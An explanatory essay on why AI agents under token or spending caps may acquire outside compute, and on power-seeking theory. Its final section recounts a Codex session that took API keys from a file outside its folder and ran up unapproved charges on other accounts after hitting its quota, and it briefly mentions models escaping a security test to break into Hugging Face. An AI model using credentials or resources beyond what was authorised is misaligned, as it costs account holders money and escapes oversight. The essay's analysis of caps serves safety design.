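# How AI agents acquire outside resources quickly under a fixed compute or spending cap

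## What a resource cap on an AI agent counts

A resource cap on an AI agent limits how much the agent may use while it works, measured in tokens, minutes, actions or dollars. Operators set caps because agents often run unattended and sometimes get stuck. A cap limits only the resources it counts, and the agent's use of other resources can be far larger. Suppose an operator allows an agent $10 of its own model use. The agent spends two cents of that on a short command that starts cloud servers costing $100 an hour. The operator owes the cloud company $2,400 for every day the servers run, even though the agent is still well within its cap.

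An agent's *metered allocation* is the compute, tokens, time or money that someone has assigned to it and that counts against its cap. An *outside resource* is compute, money or access that the agent uses but its cap does not count. Servers that the cap does not count are therefore an outside resource, even if the same operator pays for them and for the metered allocation. This gap between what an agent uses and what its cap counts is also relevant to the theoretical argument that an AI system with a bounded task and a bounded budget will itself stay bounded.

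### Agents, tools and rented computers

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. The model only produces text, which providers charge for by the token (a short word or part of one). To act, the model writes a request, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes again.

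Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes an example in which a user asks its Claude model to fix some failing tests. On the first turn, the model requests the test command and the program returns three failures. The model reads two files on the second turn, then edits one and reruns the tests on the third. The tests pass, and on the fourth turn it writes a one-line report. The length of a command in this loop is not tied to the size of its effect, so a command that rents a server can be about as short as one that runs a test.

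Renting is that easy because cloud companies sell computing through the same kind of interface, with no contract to sign each time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents servers by the hour or the second, with a 60-second minimum and no long-term commitment, according to its *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. A single large machine for AI work costs about as much as the servers in the opening example. The price-listing site Vantage's *p6-b200.48xlarge* page shows an AWS server with eight Nvidia B200 chips at $113.93 an hour on demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the same machine at $98.84 an hour in most regions when the customer reserves and pays for it in advance.

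To place such an order, the agent needs a *credential*, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use an account and charge purchases to it. (This kind of token is a secret string, unrelated to a language model's tokens.) What happens after the order depends on how the account pays.

Under prepaid billing, the customer buys credit and usage draws it down. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the minimum purchase is $5, but setup turns on automatic recharge by default, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a threshold. Customers can add a monthly recharge limit, which restricts the automatic purchases but not the use of credit already in the account. Access can continue for a while after the balance runs out, pushing it below zero, and OpenAI tells customers not to rely on the balance as an instantaneous cutoff.

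Under billing in arrears, the customer uses the service first and pays later. AWS, which compares its pricing to that of water and electricity, meters usage, issues an invoice at the end of the month and by default charges the credit card on file. According to AWS, the charge typically occurs between the first and fifth day of the next month. A server started on the second of the month can therefore run for four weeks before AWS charges the card, though the running charges appear on a billing page in the meantime.

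A *quota* is a provider's limit on how much of a resource an account may hold or request at once, not how much it may spend. A quota of ten servers allows an account to hold ten servers for a minute or for a year. OpenAI, for instance, separates its rate limits, which control how quickly a customer can use the service, from monthly usage limits, spend controls and the prepaid balance.

### Five kinds of cap

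Agent software can cap tokens, computing time, elapsed time, the number of actions, or money. A cap on one of these does little to limit the others, so careful designers use several at once. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows each task 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 100 steps and 2,100 seconds. It also sets a token budget and limits any one tool call to 120 seconds.

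The same token cap allows different amounts of spending on different models. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes a sample price list in which one model costs $0.50 per million output tokens and another costs $10. At those prices, 500,000 output tokens cost 25 cents on the first model and $5 on the second, not counting any outside resources the agent uses.

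The same software also has a "working limit" that excludes time spent waiting, for example for a model connection or a person's approval. Background processes can keep running during such a wait without counting toward the limit. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit and advises operators to always set a clock limit as well.

A wall-clock limit does not restrict how much an agent does in parallel. A script can easily request a hundred servers in ten minutes. The agent stops when the ten minutes are up, but the rental continues until something shuts the servers down.

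A cap that counts actions treats small and large ones alike. In the agent tests of *R³-Bench* (2026), which examines how models share one budget among several problems, every counted command uses one unit, and the software blocks further counted commands once the units run out. Printing a file can therefore use the same single unit as an hour of computation. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested such counts as a substitute for a money limit by running the same faulty retry loop under several agent frameworks with a spending target of $0.0054. Under the frameworks that limited only the number of calls or rounds, spending reached as much as 1395% of the target, and the overruns were largest with the models that wrote the longest answers.

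A dollar cap usually covers only spending on model tokens. UK AISI computes cost from token usage and a table of model prices, so it doesn't count the cost of a rented server. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for spending limits in the software company's agent tool, says that a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total. The tool displays a warning, but an agent on a privately hosted model could work for weeks under a 50-cent cap. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists "external cost", with a sample ceiling of $5, as a resource separate from tokens, calls, rounds, searches and compute seconds. Such a cap could cover the servers in the opening example, provided that something reports their price to the meter.

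### Leverage and overshoot

*Leverage* measures how far an action reaches beyond the agent's own meter:

leverage = value of outside resources committed by the action ÷ cost of the action on the agent's own meter

In a hypothetical example, a command costs an agent $0.02 in tokens and starts servers that cost $100 an hour in total. If the servers run for 24 hours, the leverage is $2,400 ÷ $0.02, or 120,000. If someone shuts them down after one hour, it is $100 ÷ $0.02, or 5,000. So for on-demand servers, nobody knows the leverage when the agent acts, because it grows until someone shuts the servers down. A reservation fixes the amount at purchase. In an example on AWS's price page, a customer who reserves four servers for 48 hours pays $6,041.09 up front.

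With numbers of this size, shrinking the agent's own allowance helps little. If the allowance is cut from $10 to $1, the agent can still issue fifty such commands.

*Overshoot* is what gets spent beyond a limit before use stops. It depends on the *enforcement delay*, the time between crossing the limit and the moment use stops:

overshoot ≈ spending rate × enforcement delay

Suppose a cloud account has a limit of $500, its servers cost $100 an hour, and charges take six hours to reach the system that enforces the limit. The account will overshoot by $100 × 6 = $600, for a final bill of $1,100. The overshoot grows with the rate of spending, so a delay that is harmless at ordinary rates becomes expensive if an agent can suddenly raise the rate. If the agent had started ten times as many servers, the same delay would have led to an overshoot of $6,000.

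The formula is approximate because it treats spending as continuous, when spending actually rises in steps, with each model response. Anthropic's software compares spending with the cap after each response, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of that response plus anything helper agents spend before they stop. The excess is usually small. A sample message in Docker's manual shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.0300. LaunchDarkly, a software vendor that counts tokens with a slight lag, gives an example of a run that uses 11,500 tokens against a limit of 10,000.

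Without any limit, the delay lasts until a person notices. Ye and Tan retell a story from late 2025 in which two agents sent each other clarification requests for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 invoice. That would be about $4,300 a day. Their account is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

### One cap, many agents

If each of N agents has its own cap of B, together they can spend up to N × B. Twenty agents capped at $10 each can spend $200 without any of them exceeding its cap. If agents can start other agents, each with a fresh allowance, N is not fixed, so the per-agent cap does not limit total spending.

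Docker explains that agents share its named budgets because, with separate allowances, a run could multiply its ceiling by handing work to more agents. Anthropic's dollar cap also counts spending by helper agents, and no new helper can start once the money has run out. Ye and Tan's general rule, written as an inequality, is that all agents' combined use of each resource must not exceed the system's budget B.

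Agents that share a budget can overspend it if they check the balance at the same time. If two agents both see $10 left and each then spends $8, they spend $16 in total. Khan reproduced this kind of race condition in a small program, which overspent in all 30 runs. A version that let only one agent at a time update the balance did not overspend in any run.

A cap that restarts with each session has the same effect as a cap that applies separately to each agent. In Docker's tool, a new session starts a new budget. Anthropic does not count totals from a resumed session against the cap on the current call, and clearing the conversation restarts the budget. A per-session limit therefore does not set a limit on spending per day.

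### Four questions to ask of a cap

1. Who counts?
2. Does the count come before or after use?
3. What happens at the limit?
4. Can the agent get the same resource by a path that the counter does not see?

Each party that counts an agent's resource use generally records only its own transactions. The program that runs the agent counts tokens, and the cloud company counts servers. In the opening example, both records are accurate, but neither shows that a two-cent command caused a $2,400 bill.

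When a cap is checked determines whether it can prevent an expensive action or only the one after it. Ye and Tan point out that a model call's token use is unknown until the call returns, so a check between calls cannot stop a single very expensive call. Khan instead sets aside an upper estimate of the cost before each call and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. He reports no overspending in his live tests. However, his default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, which left money unused, and the guarantee against overspending fails for models that bill for hidden reasoning beyond the requested output length. A server, by contrast, has a public hourly price but an unknown running time.

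An *enforced limit* makes the infrastructure refuse or stop further use, whatever the agent decides. An *advisory limit* is only a warning to someone or an instruction to the agent, so further use stays possible. Examples are an email to the operator and a line in the agent's instructions stating the remaining budget. Some cloud providers use names like "budget" for enforced limits, and others use them for advisory ones. An enforced limit that only halts the agent does not limit a server that is already running.

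The fourth question is the hardest because answering it requires a list of everything the agent could reach, such as a second account, a forgotten key, or a colleague's idle machine. For the agent with $10, the answer is easy. Its cap counts tokens after each response and stops the agent at $10, but it doesn't count resources the agent uses through the cloud account.

### Ability, permission and inclination

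Whether an agent acquires outside resources depends on its ability, permission and inclination, which incident reports often conflate. An agent has the *ability* if it has the tools, network access, credentials and competence to acquire them. It has *permission* if the operator allows it, and the *inclination* if the model would attempt it in that situation.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude determines which tools to call, and the operator controls whether the calls go through. Ye and Tan distinguish permission from ability, giving the example of a data analysis agent that is not allowed to use payment services even if it can technically reach them. The effectiveness of such a rule depends on the mechanism that blocks the call.

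Training can make agents more inclined to stay within a budget, up to a point. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) rewards agents for adapting to whatever budget they have, but concludes that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff". Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets. A well-trained agent may stay within an advisory limit most of the time, which is useful for controlling costs but a weak basis for a guarantee.

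The distinction also affects what a case can prove. An agent that rents servers because its user asked for them shows that it can acquire resources when permitted, but gives little evidence of whether it is inclined to. An agent that rents nothing during a test may have lacked a working key. A large bill need not involve an attempt to acquire anything. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public records of 21 agent software projects, but does not treat this sample as an estimate of how common overruns are. In his wider collection of 110 reports, which also includes missing features, the largest group concerns agents stuck in loops, retrying something that had failed.

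## Drexler's bounded services and the objection from cheap acquisition

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that AI systems built for limited tasks would have no reason to gather resources. If he is right, a cap on such a system would mostly catch accidents. He proposes that developers provide advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular task for a client, instead of as one general agent with goals of its own. The objection from cheap acquisition is that outside resources may be worth getting even for a small task, because a single action that uses little of an agent's allowance can bring in more than the whole allowance.

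### Services with bounded tasks

In this proposal, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or driving a car. The client can be a person or another program. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection of services could come to cover any task without any single system being general.

Drexler writes that "competitive systems must deliver results in bounded times and with bounded resources". Lee (2021), in the student paper *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises this as bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's bounds come from competition, which leads developers to penalise large models, long training and expensive runs, rather than from an enforced limit.

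Drexler expects such systems not to gather resources partly because their goals can be small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the "orthogonality thesis". Bostrom uses it to warn that a very intelligent system could have a bizarre goal, such as counting grains of sand, but Drexler points out that such a system could equally have a small one. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating a given sentence, and a more intelligent version would have no larger one. For a task like that, gathering resources for the long term is wasted effort.

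Drexler also expects developers who optimise a system hard for one task to strip out its capacity for others, because unused capacity costs money. Similarly, a car built for racing cannot carry a load of passengers. Optimised components of AI development systems, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Supplying a service with resources is a separate task in his scheme, so a translation service would not need to rent its own servers.

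The argument from optimisation holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and unintended effects. Drexler accepts that a service might do things nobody knows about, but argues that these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That would not rule out an order for cloud servers, which might cost an agent two cents and may be very relevant to finishing the job.

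Drexler sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he doesn't claim that every useful system will be a safe service. He singles out money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem. In one of his examples, a learning system has internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

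Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he found the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its abstract model fitted current AI quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. This difference matters for his argument about trimming, because a general language model with a command line keeps many abilities that its current task does not need. The same model can translate a sentence or order a server.

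### Resources as a means to almost any goal

In an older, opposing argument, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He describes several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), lists possible ways of getting resources from others, from trade to manipulation, theft and murder. Under the efficiency drive, a system short of compute can instead improve its methods, as the chess robot in the same text does with its search algorithm. A shortage encourages whichever option uses fewer resources.

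Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate objectives because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an agent can turn time, space, matter and energy into hardware, backups and protection, which serve almost any goal. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". He points out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps them with many of their other goals. Likewise, an agent might rent servers because they help with its task, without having any drive to acquire them.

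Drexler grants that a small goal can lead to large acquisitions. He recalls Marvin Minsky noting, around 1990, that an agent trying to play the best possible game of chess could convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that instrumental convergence applies to a wide range of goals, but only those of indefinite scope and duration. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation similarly depends on the goal extending some way into the future.

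A lot depends on how long a task must last before acquiring resources is worthwhile. According to Self-Aware Systems, most resources are in space, and an agent would need a very long-lived goal to benefit from them. But renting servers can be worthwhile for a task that lasts an afternoon.

### The formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe has n regions. At each step, the agent takes an action aᵢ in region i, and this action and the region's current state sᵢ determine its next state.

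The agent starts with a set of resources, R⁰. At each step it divides some or all of its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. It can always halt, even with nothing. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, so that

next resources = resources left unallocated + resources that come back from the regions.

"Resources" here is a broad term that includes technology as well as energy and matter, so it could include a cloud credential. When the run ends, each region adds Uᵢ(sᵢ) to the agent's score, where sᵢ is the region's final state. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

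The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region contributes the same amount. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that relies on some resources, returns them at every step, and produces something new at least once. Solar panels illustrate this because they collect enough energy to replace what was used to make them. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources.

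The central theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose that a plan for the other regions needs extra resources but scores higher than the agent can score in those regions without resources from this one. Suppose also that a cheap lunch in this region supplies the extra resources in time, without using anything the plan needs elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy includes resource-producing actions in this region.

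In the proof, any strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, while the strategy that combines the plan with the cheap lunch scores more than u elsewhere. The region contributes the same amount in both cases, so no strategy that takes nothing from it can be the best one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a weaker result for resources that are available but not necessarily useful. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes resource-producing actions in the region. In a third theorem, the region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δ. The agent still takes the resources whenever they make possible a plan whose score exceeds u by more than Δ.

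In the toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy or spend one unit to flip a bit, and it scores points for ones. If a region doesn't count toward its score, the agent burns all of that region's bits or all but one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many zeros as a single region has bits.

The model makes a number of assumptions:

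- The sets of regions, states, actions and resources are finite, and the agent ends every run by halting in all regions.
- Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.
- The score is a sum over regions and depends only on their final states. What happens along the way has no value or cost of its own.
- Each action has one definite result, and the agent finds the best feasible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this amounts to assuming more or less omniscience.
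- Extra resources never do any harm. Storing them is free, and taking them carries no penalty unless some region's score includes one.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on. Other agents appear only as part of how a region behaves, and the model can represent shutdown only crudely.

The theorems are not deep, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They are useful here because the model includes a fixed budget. The agent starts with resources R⁰ and nobody gives it more, yet under the theorem's conditions its best strategy is still to acquire more.

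A cheap lunch has to return the resources it uses, which does not fit a token cap because an agent cannot recover the tokens it spends placing an order. The comparison in the proof still works if the agent has enough tokens for both the order and the rest of its plan.

### A small stock that buys a larger one

Suppose an agent has a metered allowance of 10 units of compute. One region is its task, which is to process 30 files that take one unit each, and its score is the number of files it finishes. The other region is a cloud account that the agent is indifferent to, where it can place a single order that uses 2 units of its allowance and provides 25 units of outside compute.

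Without the order, the agent finishes 10 files. With it, the agent has 10 − 2 + 25 = 33 units, which is enough for all 30 files. Every optimal plan therefore includes the order, and the agent never exceeds its cap. The order's leverage is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5, far below the 120,000 in the earlier example of cloud servers running for a day.

The gain from ordering depends on the size of the allowance:

| Allowance | Files without the order | Files with the order | Gain |
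|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not affordable | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| 5 | 5 | 28 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Tightening the cap from 20 units to 10 doubles the gain. The gain stays high until the cap falls below the price of the order, then drops to zero. A cap that low prevents the order, but it also limits the agent to finishing one file. In this example, the agent has a reason to acquire outside resources whenever the cap is high enough for the order but too low for the whole task.

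### When a cap is enough

Let B be the agent's remaining allowance and V(x) the best result it can achieve with x units of compute. An acquiring plan uses up c units of the allowance and brings in g units from outside. If inside and outside compute are interchangeable, the plan improves the result exactly when

c ≤ B and V(B − c + g) > V(B).

An agent under a cap therefore has no reason to acquire outside resources if every plan for doing so would exceed its remaining allowance, or if no plan within the allowance would help with the task.

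The plan that needs the smallest allowance can be hard to find because it may combine several orders. Suppose an order for 25 units takes 12, so an agent with 10 units cannot place it. A smaller order takes 2 units and provides 5. If the agent can use outside compute for further orders, it can place the small order first, which leaves it with 13 units, then use 12 for the large one and end up with 26. An operator who compared only the large order with the allowance would wrongly conclude that the cap was tight enough. If acquiring compute takes nothing from the allowance, c is zero and no cap is small enough to prevent it. An idle machine that the agent can already reach comes close to this case.

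The cap only prevents plans that exceed it. The agent can still carry out a useless plan within the cap, and by the weaker theorem some optimal strategies may include one. To rule it out, the score has to include a penalty for acquiring resources. In the example with an allowance of 10, the order is worth 20 extra files, so the penalty has to exceed the value of 20 files.

Drexler's condition that the objective should penalize resource use works only if the penalty also covers outside resources. Suppose the allowance is 30 units, enough for all 30 files. With no penalty, the agent scores 30 whether or not it orders outside compute, so it has no reason to place the order. Now suppose developers subtract 0.1 points for each metered unit the agent uses. Without the order, it scores 30 − 3 = 27. With the order, it uses 2 units on ordering and 5 on the files that the outside compute does not cover,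 so it scores 30 − 0.7 = 29.3.

Even without such a penalty, an ample compute allowance removes an agent's motive to acquire more only if extra compute eventually stops helping. It does for processing 30 files, but an agent trying to play the best possible game of chess may never reach that point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar argument against the claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that having plenty of resources elsewhere gives an agent no reason to refuse more, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking them.

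A developer could instead ask for a result that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested agents that accept any plan above a certain threshold, but they doubt it would be safe. With an ample allowance, the agent could at least reach the target without the order. But with an allowance of 10 and a target of 30 files, every plan that reaches the target includes the order.

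### What defenders can reply

Defenders of bounded services can answer that many real tasks are like translating a sentence, which takes a second on one machine and would not benefit from a hundred extra servers. In terms of the condition above, V is flat, so the agent gains nothing by acquiring more resources. This is a good reply for such tasks, but the size of the cap hardly matters for them either. It is less convincing for debugging a large program or running a series of experiments. These tasks also end, but nobody knows beforehand how much compute they will take, so an allowance that looked ample at the start can prove too small.

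Short runs help too, because resources that arrive after the deadline are useless. If servers take five minutes to start and the run ends in four, the agent has no reason to order them. But with ten minutes left, a hundred servers would provide 5 × 100 = 500 server-minutes, compared with ten from a single machine that is already running. A short run protects well against slow acquisitions, and against fast ones when the task's steps must happen one after another. The formal model doesn't help much here because it has no penalty for taking longer. In the toy example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add steps to a strategy when there is something to gain.

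The argument also assumes an agent that finds the best plan, which no real system reliably does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model cannot show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, places their work in a wider family of theorems about power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction. Drexler adds that rewards in reinforcement learning are signals that shape a system during training, and the finished system need not pursue reward or anything like it.

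Low prices weaken this reply but don't defeat it. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a powerful system that only approximates the best plan would very likely take the same resources if it could figure out how. Figuring out how is most of the difficulty with resources in space, but with a cloud account it can take one short command, which an agent might find while looking for a way past some obstacle. Observed incidents are better evidence than any theorem of whether current models would use that command. In one such incident, a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moved to a second account when its quota ran out.

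Drexler's framework also contains a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's motives. Just before his remark about bounded times and resources, he notes that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and that a component cannot pass on information it does not have. A credential is such information. If a separate service supplies the resources, the system doing the task does not need a key to the cloud account, and without one it cannot order resources itself, however large its allowance.

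This works only if the agent cannot find a key elsewhere, such as in a file it reads for its task. It also depends on how the supplying service handles requests. If the service approves everything, requesting servers is about as easy for the agent as ordering them directly.

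## A Codex session that moved to a second account when its quota ran out

In July 2026, a coding agent with a limited allowance found keys in a file it could read, and its work continued through accounts that the allowance did not cover. The developer who paid for this, posting as dev112, described the case on OpenAI's community forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). The OpenAI charges were small, about $453 in one day. Three different limits applied to the spending or the work behind it, but only one of them stopped anything.

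### Ten sessions and one set of keys

The developer had a large batch of images and videos to analyse and split it among ten Codex sessions. The sessions ran unattended on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a quota of Codex use. Each had written instructions to keep working until its share was complete and a list of prohibitions, one of which was using the ChatGPT website. The list did not mention OpenAI's API, which lets programs call the company's models and is billed by the token, because the developer had no plan to use it.

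The sessions ran inside the project folder of a web application. The application's configuration file held a key for OpenAI's API and another for Google's Gemini models. dev112 first wrote that this file was in the session's working folder, then corrected this in a later reply. The keys were at the top of the project and the session had started a few levels down, so it had gone outside its own folder to get them, and nothing had prevented it from doing so.

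By the developer's account, one session then used up its subscription quota. A notice suggested buying more credits or trying again on 25 July. Instead, the session wrote programs that sent the images and videos straight to the API and billed the application's API keys. From the first draft, the programs could use either OpenAI or Google. The session checked that it could reach OpenAI's servers and ran a pilot of six items. While it waited for the answers, it wrote the program for the next stage, which would not start until all 1,367 results from another stage were in.

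OpenAI's billing export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, all through a single key, or about 32,000 tokens and 24 cents per request. Google also charged for its share, but the same Gemini key served the live application, so the developer could not separate those charges from the application's. The full cost therefore exceeded $453 by an unknown amount.

The last batch that dev112 mentions ended at 23:22 UTC that day. It is unclear from the post whether the programs had finished by then or someone had stopped them. Afterwards the developer disabled the keys in the file, shut down the Codex processes and replaced the keys.

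### One user's account, and a problem with its order

All of this comes from one developer, who cites transcript excerpts, the billing export, invoices and screenshots. No outsider has published a check of the originals. OpenAI's support staff closed the first case without compensation. An OpenAI employee later replied on the forum that a team was looking into it, and OpenAI then closed the thread because its internal teams were already reviewing the issue. OpenAI has not published any findings.

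The order of events is also less certain than the post's title suggests. The developer told another forum member that the limit notice came before the programs. But according to the line numbers in the post, the first draft of a program is at the very top of the transcript, the pilot is around line 1,100, and the limit notice is at the end, around line 4,434. If the transcript is in chronological order, the session was using the paid API before it reached the limit shown there.

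The session also wrote a new 612-line program while the pilot's API calls were still pending, which supports this reading. A Codex session on a subscription can't write anything without quota, so this one must have had some left at that moment. Perhaps it had hit the limit once before, and someone had resumed it. Or perhaps it chose the API early on because sending thousands of files to a model from a script is an ordinary way to do such a job, and the scripts could run without the session once its quota ran out.

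In both versions, the agent used an outside resource that nobody had offered it, but the two versions suggest different motives. If the notice came first, the agent got around a limit it had just hit. If the programs came first, the quota may have had nothing to do with the choice, and a larger quota would not have prevented the bill.

### Why the agent's own log showed nothing

The developer discovered the spending on OpenAI's billing dashboard. Codex's log of its own requests contained only traffic under the subscription, because the programs the session had written ran as separate processes and made their own connections to OpenAI and Google. For those programs, the log recorded only that the session had started a script.

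OpenAI's first-line support described the same mechanism, but only conditionally. They said that if a Codex workflow ran local scripts that read the key and called the API directly, OpenAI would bill that traffic as API usage, separately from the subscription. This confirms how OpenAI bills such calls, but not that the agent caused these charges. The dashboard adds a little support for the script explanation, since it lists the model as a dated version of GPT-5.5, while the session itself ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

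OpenAI could have kept a more detailed record of the API calls, but dev112 had not turned on that logging, and it does not work retroactively. When support asked for the IDs of a few sample requests, dev112 had none.

The session's transcript showed it writing the programs and waiting for API responses. Anyone reading along would have had a good chance of catching it, but ten sessions were running unattended and nobody was reading the transcripts.

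### Three limits

OpenAI enforced the subscription quota in real time. Its *Beyond rate limits* explains that billing for Codex only after use would have caused lag and overages, so the company combined those limits with credits that customers can buy. When the quota ran out, the session stopped, and a human had to choose between waiting and paying. According to dev112, nobody chose to pay. The limit held, but it didn't count use of OpenAI's API, so the API could keep serving the job after the session stopped.

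In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, by contrast, the agent's usage stayed metered. Another forum user describes an overnight run that used up the rest of a weekly allowance and then more than $700 in extra credits, but produced almost nothing useful. The user's spending cap finally ended the run because the agent's usage counted toward it.

The developer had set a monthly **organisation limit** of $600 on API spending, with alerts at 80% and 100%. OpenAI counted spending against this limit too, adding up charges after use. Requests continued past $600, and July closed at $812.47, 35% over the limit. Spending could also go through Google, whose charges OpenAI does not count.

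Without the spending on 19 July, the month's total would have been about $359. Even if all of that had been spent before the programs started, an enforced limit would still have left $241 available, more than half of what they spent, so it would have prevented less than half of the loss. Once the limit was reached, the cutoff would also have blocked the developer's own application until someone raised the limit or the month ended.

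Automatic recharge kept the prepaid account from running out of credit, which would have stopped the spending. During the incident, OpenAI charged the developer's card three times to top up the balance, for $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52, or $329.25 in total. The other $124 or so of the day's usage presumably came from credit already in the account.

The developer had capped automatic recharges at $600 a month, and the three known payments did not reach that amount. If the incident had gone on longer, this cap was the limit most likely to have ended it. But it did not cover credit already in the account or bought by hand, which may explain how the account reached $812 despite having two settings of $600.

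Automatic recharge can run up a bill like this without any second account. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes leaving Codex running while he spent two weeks in Europe. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data over and over. He had never set a limit on recharges, and OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

### What OpenAI's limit meant in July 2026

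dev112 does not claim that the $600 limit malfunctioned, only that it behaved like a notification. That is probably what it was, although OpenAI had made this hard to know.

When OpenAI introduced limits for individual projects in 2024, its interface stated that it would reject requests above them, which the programmer Simon Willison noted with relief in *OpenAI*. A later OpenAI help text, quoted in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes the same kind of setting, a monthly budget, as a soft threshold beyond which requests continue. But a forum member complained in *Pricing page* that OpenAI's price list still stated that the company would "stop serving your requests" once customers reached their budget.

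Customers disagreed about what the setting did in practice. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread from around May 2026, one customer says no hard limit had worked for about a year. Another disagrees, saying project limits had worked until five days earlier, cutting off access a few minutes after spending went over. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, users report that OpenAI changed the organisation's budget from a cutoff to an alert without telling them. Support told a user in *Project limits not being respected* that project limits only trigger notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

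The best evidence of how the limit worked on 19 July is OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which announces hard spend limits as a new feature on 22 July, three days after the spending. The developer's $600 limit was therefore most likely advisory. The screenshot of the setting was taken after the end of the month, so it doesn't show how OpenAI worded the page when the developer set the limit. Someone who had read the price list could reasonably have expected the requests to stop.

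### A breach or a gap in the instructions?

The instructions ruled out one route, didn't mention the API, and required the session to keep going. One forum member called it user error because the developer had left something valuable unprotected. Another pointed out that Codex often tries a different route when it can't connect to the code-hosting site GitHub on its first try, and that users mostly want it to. dev112 agreed that the same habit was probably the cause, but replied that changing the connection to GitHub costs nothing.

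The opposing argument is that no list of prohibitions can name every route, so omitting one is weak evidence of consent. The keys were in the file for the web application to use. If the limit notice did come first, OpenAI had just asked the account holder in that session to wait or pay, and Codex continued working without an answer.

Both sides can be right, because the session broke no explicit rule that dev112 reports, but nobody had authorised it to spend the money. According to a reply in the thread, "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost".

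Anyone with the key can charge the account, and the provider can't tell whether a request comes from the web application or from a program that an agent wrote an hour earlier. But spending is authorised only if the account holder has agreed to it, usually for a particular purpose and a rough amount. An employee given a company card for train tickets can use it to buy a television, even though the company never agreed to that. In the Codex case, only the developer knew what spending they had agreed to. The key held no record of it, so no software between the session and the two providers could have checked it.

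It is harder to judge how inclined Codex is to do this. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that in agentic coding tasks the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody asked for, though the absolute rates remain low. The developer had expected Codex to stop and ask because Anthropic's Claude Code always had, but that is one person's experience with two products. Nor can one session in ten be treated as the rate at which Codex switches accounts when its quota runs out, because dev112 leaves out the other nine sessions as irrelevant and doesn't mention whether any of them also ran out of quota.

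dev112 also compares the case to a much larger one from the same month, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both, the developer argues, a model under pressure to reach a goal took whatever path was within reach. I would not lean on this comparison, one might say, if the question is what the Codex session was willing to break. The models in the security test exploited an undisclosed software vulnerability to reach the internet. The Codex session opened a file that it had every technical right to open.

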